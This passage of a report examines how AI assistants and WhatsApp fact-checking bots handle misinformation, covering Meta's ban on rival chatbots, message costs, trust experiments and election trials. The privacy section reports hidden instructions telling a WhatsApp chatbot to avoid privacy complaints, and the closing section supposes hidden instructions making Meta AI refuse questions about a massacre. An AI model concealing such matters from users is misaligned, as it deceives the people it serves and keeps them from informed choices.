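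Full Fact's trial comes closer to showing what a new fact-check contributes, because Full Fact asked the assistants the same questions before and after publication. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window was real, then corrected their answers once the fact-check was online. Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, but other outlets may also have contributed by reporting on the same claims in the meantime. A fact-check did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was genuine after the fact-check was published.

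Fact-checking in a language can depend on a single organisation. Factnameh, for example, is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Mentions rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By 8 April there had been 560, in 17 languages.

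Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 160 children and five staff members. Posts on X claimed that the footage came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh started checking within hours and traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. Nearly two-thirds of Grok's mentions of Factnameh came in the first two days, so a fast local fact-checker can improve an assistant's sources even at the start of a war. In a language with no fact-checker, Grok would have had no such work to cite. However, the count doesn't show how many of Grok's replies were right, and ASL19, which publishes Factnameh, has an interest in the result.

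There is some evidence that assistants can check claims without published fact-checks. GPT-4o's search version linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers, and it also cited news outlets and government sites. But it may have read fact-checks that it did not cite. A better test would compare the assistant's answers when it can search the whole web with its answers when only fact-checkers' websites are blocked. If blocking those sites barely reduced accuracy in English but sharply reduced it in Hausa, that would suggest that other reporting can replace fact-checks only where there is plenty of it.

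Fact-checkers can also make their work easier for assistants to find by letting AI companies' programs read their websites. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Blocking may protect an organisation's income, since a reader who gets the answer from an assistant has less reason to visit its site. BOOM noticed that many of the bots' replies on X cited fact-checkers, including BOOM, but it still advised readers not to rely on the bots.

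Assistants may also lead people to do less checking themselves. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how active Community Notes would have been if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline in proposed notes and suggested that people may be using the bots instead, though their data could not show the cause.

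## AI assistants inside messaging apps

AI assistants that appear in WhatsApp as contacts appeal particularly to people on limited data plans in countries that exempt WhatsApp from data charges, according to 9to5Mac. But Meta decides who may offer these assistants, and in January 2026 it barred its rivals' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp in most of the world.

The assistants differ in where they look for answers. A bot run by a fact-checker relies mainly on fact-checks and a few trusted outlets. AskVera, a specialised bot, searches hundreds of approved sources. General assistants, such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, try to answer almost anything.

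### Three designs

Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, fully launched its WhatsApp chatbot in May 2024. A language model interprets each question, and the bot searches only sources that Dubawa trusts. If a news report contradicts a fact-check, the bot bases its answer on the fact-check. This is sensible unless the news is more recent, for example when officials withdraw a medicine described as safe in an older fact-check.

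The Indian news site The Quint built its bot with Meedan and opened it first to subscribers, on WhatsApp and Telegram. The bot answers questions in English and Hindi using about 200 of the site's recent stories. Old hoaxes keep coming back, so such a small collection may lack many of the fact-checks people need. When the bot has no answer, it alerts the site's journalists, who can investigate.

AskVera belongs to LaReponse.tech, a volunteer group of technology workers. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to search more than 300 fact-checking sites and news outlets. The group says AskVera tells users when none of these sources has addressed a claim, which would be the right answer for the woman in Kano who asked about expired vaccines. A committee of experts, including the editor-in-chief of Africa Check's French edition, helps evaluate the answers and the list of sources.

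People can also phone AskVera and ask their question aloud. This works on any phone, needs no internet access, and doesn't require callers to read or type. However, the number is a French landline, so a call from Benin could easily cost more than the mobile data it saves.

General assistants can try to answer questions that no fact-checker has covered, but nobody has approved their sources in advance. They also tend to accept more kinds of input. In 2024, Meta began letting users ask Meta AI questions by voice and send it photographs, at first in only a few countries.

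| | Sources | Input | Who handles mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubawa | Fact-checks and trusted outlets | Questions in words | Its own staff |
| The Quint | About 200 recent stories | Text only | Its journalists, by email |
| AskVera | Over 300 approved sites | Text or a phone call | Volunteers, through an error form |
| Meta AI | Training and the web | Text, with photos and speech in some places | Meta, with no named editor |

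The Quint's bot cannot take images or video, and Dubawa and AskVera mention only questions put in words. Someone who receives a voice note in which a bank director seems to say the bank has collapsed therefore has to type out the claim or say it over the phone. The bot may be able to check whether the bank is failing, which matters more to a saver, but not whether the voice is really the director's.

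### What each reply costs

Users pay only data and phone charges for these bots, but the organisations that run them have to pay for replies. Until the end of September 2026, the bots could reply on WhatsApp free of charge for 24 hours after a user's last message. Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), each phone number now gets 1,000 free replies a month, and the organisation pays for the rest. The price in Nigeria is reportedly about one US cent per message (Dubawa, *Misleading! WhatsApp not set to charge Nigerians N14 per message*). ICTworks' *Meta wants to charge for WhatsApp messages* notes that the change also affects chatbots for health, education and emotional support, whose users could previously talk for as long as they liked.

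Message charges may have little effect on most tiplines. Those on Meedan's software averaged about 2,500 users in 2025, or just over 200 a month, so they could send each user nearly five messages before paying anything. A chatbot uses up the free allowance faster because a greeting, a menu and each follow-up answer count as separate messages.

For a Nigerian bot sending 10,000 replies a month, delivery would cost about $91 (9,000 × $0.0101), but the AI could cost far more. Meta estimates that an advanced model from another company costs about nine cents a reply, or $900 in this example, and that its own business agent costs four to five cents, including delivery. Meta has an interest in making its rivals look expensive, but its nine-cent estimate is close to what Qazi and colleagues paid per claim with o1-preview. The far cheaper small model in their test made more mistakes, but it would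 probably be less risky in a bot that mostly looks up existing fact-checks, because those articles already contain the verdict.

A small organisation may also run out of replies. If it has not registered a way to pay, Meta stops delivering its replies after the first 1,000 each month. A volunteer group could reach that limit the day before an election and be unable to answer anyone on election day.

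### How Meta shut out rival assistants

Before October 2025, WhatsApp's business terms placed no limits on AI assistants, and ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity were all available on the app. Meta then banned assistants from other companies. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, according to *AI chatbots and competition law*, a summary by the law firm TLT.

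According to PPC Land (2026), Meta told Brazil's competition authority that the assistants sent far more messages than ordinary businesses and had caused at least three system failures. The authority was not persuaded. It saw a pattern in which Meta had welcomed other companies' assistants, then introduced its own, then excluded the others.

Meta also argued that people could still use rival assistants through the assistants' own apps and websites. This is a good argument when people have plenty of mobile data, but it is much weaker when they can only afford to use WhatsApp.

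Italy's regulator ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same on 12 January 2026. Meta then exempted users with Italian and Brazilian phone numbers. A court in Brazil suspended the Brazilian regulator's order on 23 January, but by March Meta was again listing Brazil as a country where the law required it to admit rivals.

From 16 February Meta charged rivals in Italy about $0.0691 for each AI-generated reply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. At that rate, a rival that sent ten replies a month to each of a million people would owe $691,000 a month. On 4 March Meta revised its policy to admit rivals for a fee in the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

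The European Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access until the competition investigation ends. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. The Commission's full decision, published later, also rejected Meta's technical arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

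The return of rival assistants was not worldwide. Under Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), they may operate only where the law requires Meta to allow them. Meta updated its list of countries on 15 October 2026:

| Where the user's number is from | Rival general assistants | Charge to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area (30 countries) | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
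| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
| Brazil | Allowed | Per message |
| Everywhere else | Barred | Not applicable |

No African or South Asian country is on the list, so people with Nigerian, Kenyan, Indian or Pakistani numbers cannot use ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact under these rules. Many of them have few other ways to check a message.

Part of Africa could still get access. In February 2026 the competition commission of COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, opened an investigation after a complaint from AdLegal, a Ugandan consumer group. Digital Policy Alert's *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission investigation into Meta Platforms* lists the case as under deliberation and names 19 countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. Natoolo writes in *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta* that the EU's order put new pressure on the commission. Meta says the ban was necessary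 to protect the platform's integrity, according to Mwanaspoti's *Comesa's Meta probe raises local AI bots control stakes*. A ruling against Meta would not cover Nigeria, South Africa or Benin, which are not among the 19 countries.

Where Meta AI is the only general assistant on WhatsApp, users have to leave the app to get a second opinion. This matters because disagreement between assistants is a useful warning, and Grok and Perplexity often disagreed with each other on X.

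### Whether the ban covers fact-checking bots

WhatsApp's ban on AI chatbots applies to AI providers whose technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offer, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. TLT explains that businesses may still use AI to support their main service.

The bots of Dubawa and The Quint are probably safe under this rule, because both organisations publish journalism and the AI helps people find it. Meta still promotes access to fact-checking organisations on WhatsApp in nearly 50 countries.

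AskVera is harder to classify. Its main service could be fact-checking, with AI as a tool, or it could be an AI that answers questions. The second reading would seem to put AskVera under the ban, but Meta's rules on where AI providers may operate refer to "general-purpose" assistants, and AskVera handles only fact-checking.

Researchers still planned to use AskVera in Benin in April 2026, three months after the ban took full effect. They also planned to offer students there a general chatbot on WhatsApp, although Benin is not on Meta's list. They may have used Meta AI, or Meta may enforce the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. A written exemption for fact-checkers would remove the doubt for organisations deciding whether to build a bot.

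### Whether people follow a bot's verdict

*Fact Checking Chatbot* tested how 527 residents of Singapore responded to verdicts in a chat. They looked at screenshots of a WhatsApp-like bot and judged whether 16 headlines were true. Each screenshot included a verdict attributed to the government's website, The Straits Times, an "Artificial Intelligence fact checking system" or no named source. The researchers deliberately made half of the verdicts wrong.

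| Source of the verdict | Verdicts that participants followed | Trust in the source, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 68% | 4.51 |
| The Straits Times (trust: Singapore news outlets) | 61% | 5.01 |
| No named source | 61% | |
| Government | 58% | 5.45 |

Participants followed AI verdicts most, although they said they trusted AI least. The researchers suggest that people may see a computer as more objective and may be wary of a government that judges claims about itself, as the government often did in this study. Participants judged claims most accurately with a correct AI verdict and least accurately with an incorrect one.

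Across all four sources, participants followed 71% of the correct verdicts and 53% of the wrong ones, so they judged 71% of headlines correctly after a correct verdict and 47% after a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a bot that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 69% of headlines correctly (0.9 × 71 + 0.1 × 47). With a bot that was right 60% of the time, they would judge about 61% correctly. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because people could learn which bot to trust.

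Every headline came with a verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether a bot is better than no bot. It also seems to date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so participants had little experience of AI that answers questions. All were fluent in English, and only 4.8% (about 25 people) had no more than primary schooling.

### Trials during elections in Benin and Brazil

The trial in Benin gives people real chatbots instead of screenshots. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 students in person at two public universities around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. The researchers randomly assign 1,000 students each to no chatbot, a general chatbot on WhatsApp, or the same chatbot plus AskVera. Students given chatbots can use them as much or as little as they like from 2 April to 15 May. The researchers cover the cost and encourage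 use with paid quizzes.

Comparing the first two groups will show whether a general chatbot changes what students know and believe about politics, whether they vote and for whom. Comparing the last two will show what AskVera adds for people who already have a general chatbot. No group gets AskVera alone, so the trial cannot show how well it works for people without a general chatbot.

If all 3,000 students finish, the trial should reliably detect differences of about 0.13 standard deviations or more between groups. The gain in discernment from six months of fact-checks in South Africa was 0.06, so the trial could easily miss a similar effect in Benin. The registration, dated April 2026, lists the trial as ongoing until June 2027 and contains no results.

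The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections. People who are sceptical of electoral institutions will have short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp. The AI will use techniques such as motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The researchers will test whether these conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories and increase trust in the democratic process. The description gives no results.

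This approach could help people who would never question a message themselves, because the conversation does not depend on their asking for a fact-check. But greater trust in elections does not always mean more accurate beliefs, since talking someone out of a justified complaint about a polling station would also raise trust. The results will be more convincing if the researchers also check that participants still believe true criticisms of how officials ran the election.

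### Who asks a bot

A bot can only help people who doubt a message and know that the bot exists. Dubawa reported just over 1,100 requests from more than 250 users after the launch in May 2024, in a country of over 200 million people. That is an average of about four requests per user, so some people came back, but Dubawa names low engagement as a major problem. It also sees language as a barrier and wants to add more languages.

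General assistants may have an advantage over fact-checkers' bots because someone who already uses Meta AI for homework or recipes does not need to find and save a new number to ask about a rumour. The assistants' answers therefore matter, even if the bots have better sources.

None of these studies measures how many people with little schooling use an assistant. Dubawa designed its prompts to be easy for people with poor digital skills, but its figures do not separate these people from other users. The Benin trial recruits only university students. Most of the low-literate Pakistani workers who tried the Pehchaan app liked its chat assistant best, but a researcher had shown them the app and played the part of the AI.

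Researchers could use AskVera's phone line to gather better evidence at little cost. They could give the number to a random sample of households, cover the call charges and count who was still calling after three months. If people with little schooling called as often as their neighbours, that would suggest that reading and typing keep them away from other bots.

### Sending private messages to a company

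When a member forwards an encrypted message to a bot, the bot's operator becomes a recipient and can read it. Questions to AskVera go to both LaReponse.tech and OpenAI's model. The person who wrote the original message has not agreed to this sharing. In the study by Nayak and colleagues, Indian group administrators had similar objections to letting software read their members' messages.

The risk is small for a rumour that thousands of people have already forwarded. A member can also type out the claim and leave out names. This is harder with a voice note, because the recording contains someone's voice, and harder still for a person who cannot easily type.

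The assistant may also not tell users about the risk. Ofonagoro (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*, reports that hidden instructions told a WhatsApp chatbot to avoid the subject. An independent source is therefore a better place to learn what a company does with users' messages.

The access dispute also involves privacy. The Italian and Brazilian regulators warned that the ban would leave Meta AI as the only assistant able to learn from its conversations with WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land. Admitting rivals would let people choose which company to trust, but more companies would receive private messages.

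### Whether people stop checking for themselves

An assistant that gives good answers could weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged pairs of headlines and pictures, half real and half fabricated. They discussed the pairs with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to change their minds if they were wrong, then judged new pairs without help.

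Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new pairs alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they had become worse at spotting fakes.

This is a reason for concern, but the evidence is weak. In each session, participants also judged pairs without help before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over the month. If they had been losing the skill, it should have fallen there too. They may instead have been tired after long conversations, which could run to nine rounds per item. All 67 people used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. Each unaided test also had only a few new items.

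The gain would probably be smaller than 21% in everyday use, because Rani and colleagues first removed the six items their system got wrong.

Over-reliance also matters less for people who have no habit of checking. The Pakistani workers, for example, mostly relied on instinct or asked someone such as an educated relative. If a bot replaced the relative, the result would depend on which was right more often. That could vary by subject, since a relative may be more reliable about the local clinic and a bot about vaccines.

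### Wrong answers and political pressure

A bot's wrong answer can mislead more people than a relative's bad advice to one family, because the bot can repeat it to everyone who asks. Participants in Singapore agreed with 53% of the wrong verdicts. At that rate, if 10,000 people asked about a rumour and got the same wrong verdict, about 5,300 would agree with it, though some of them would have reached the same conclusion without the bot. Many could also post the answer in their groups, where it would reach people who had never asked.

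A fact-checker that keeps a record of its conversations can send a correction to everyone who got the wrong answer, though WhatsApp will usually charge for a correction sent more than a day after the user's last message. General assistants write a new answer each time, so two members of a family may get different verdicts on the same message. That makes it less likely that everyone gets a wrong answer, but it makes mistakes harder to trace and correct.

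Governments may also press a provider to change or withhold answers. The access dispute has shown that Meta will run WhatsApp differently in different countries when the authorities require it. Regulators made Meta let more assistants in, but a government could demand that Meta AI refuse questions about a massacre or a stolen election. Meta could easily comply by using hidden instructions, and users might never notice.

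Local fact-checkers are often easier to intimidate than a foreign company because they live under the government they report on. The founder of Fact-Check Congo had to leave her country after threats. AskVera's volunteers are safer, but they depend on what other journalists can publish. A government could also ask Meta to block their WhatsApp number. They have a phone line that Meta couldn't block, though a national telephone company could.
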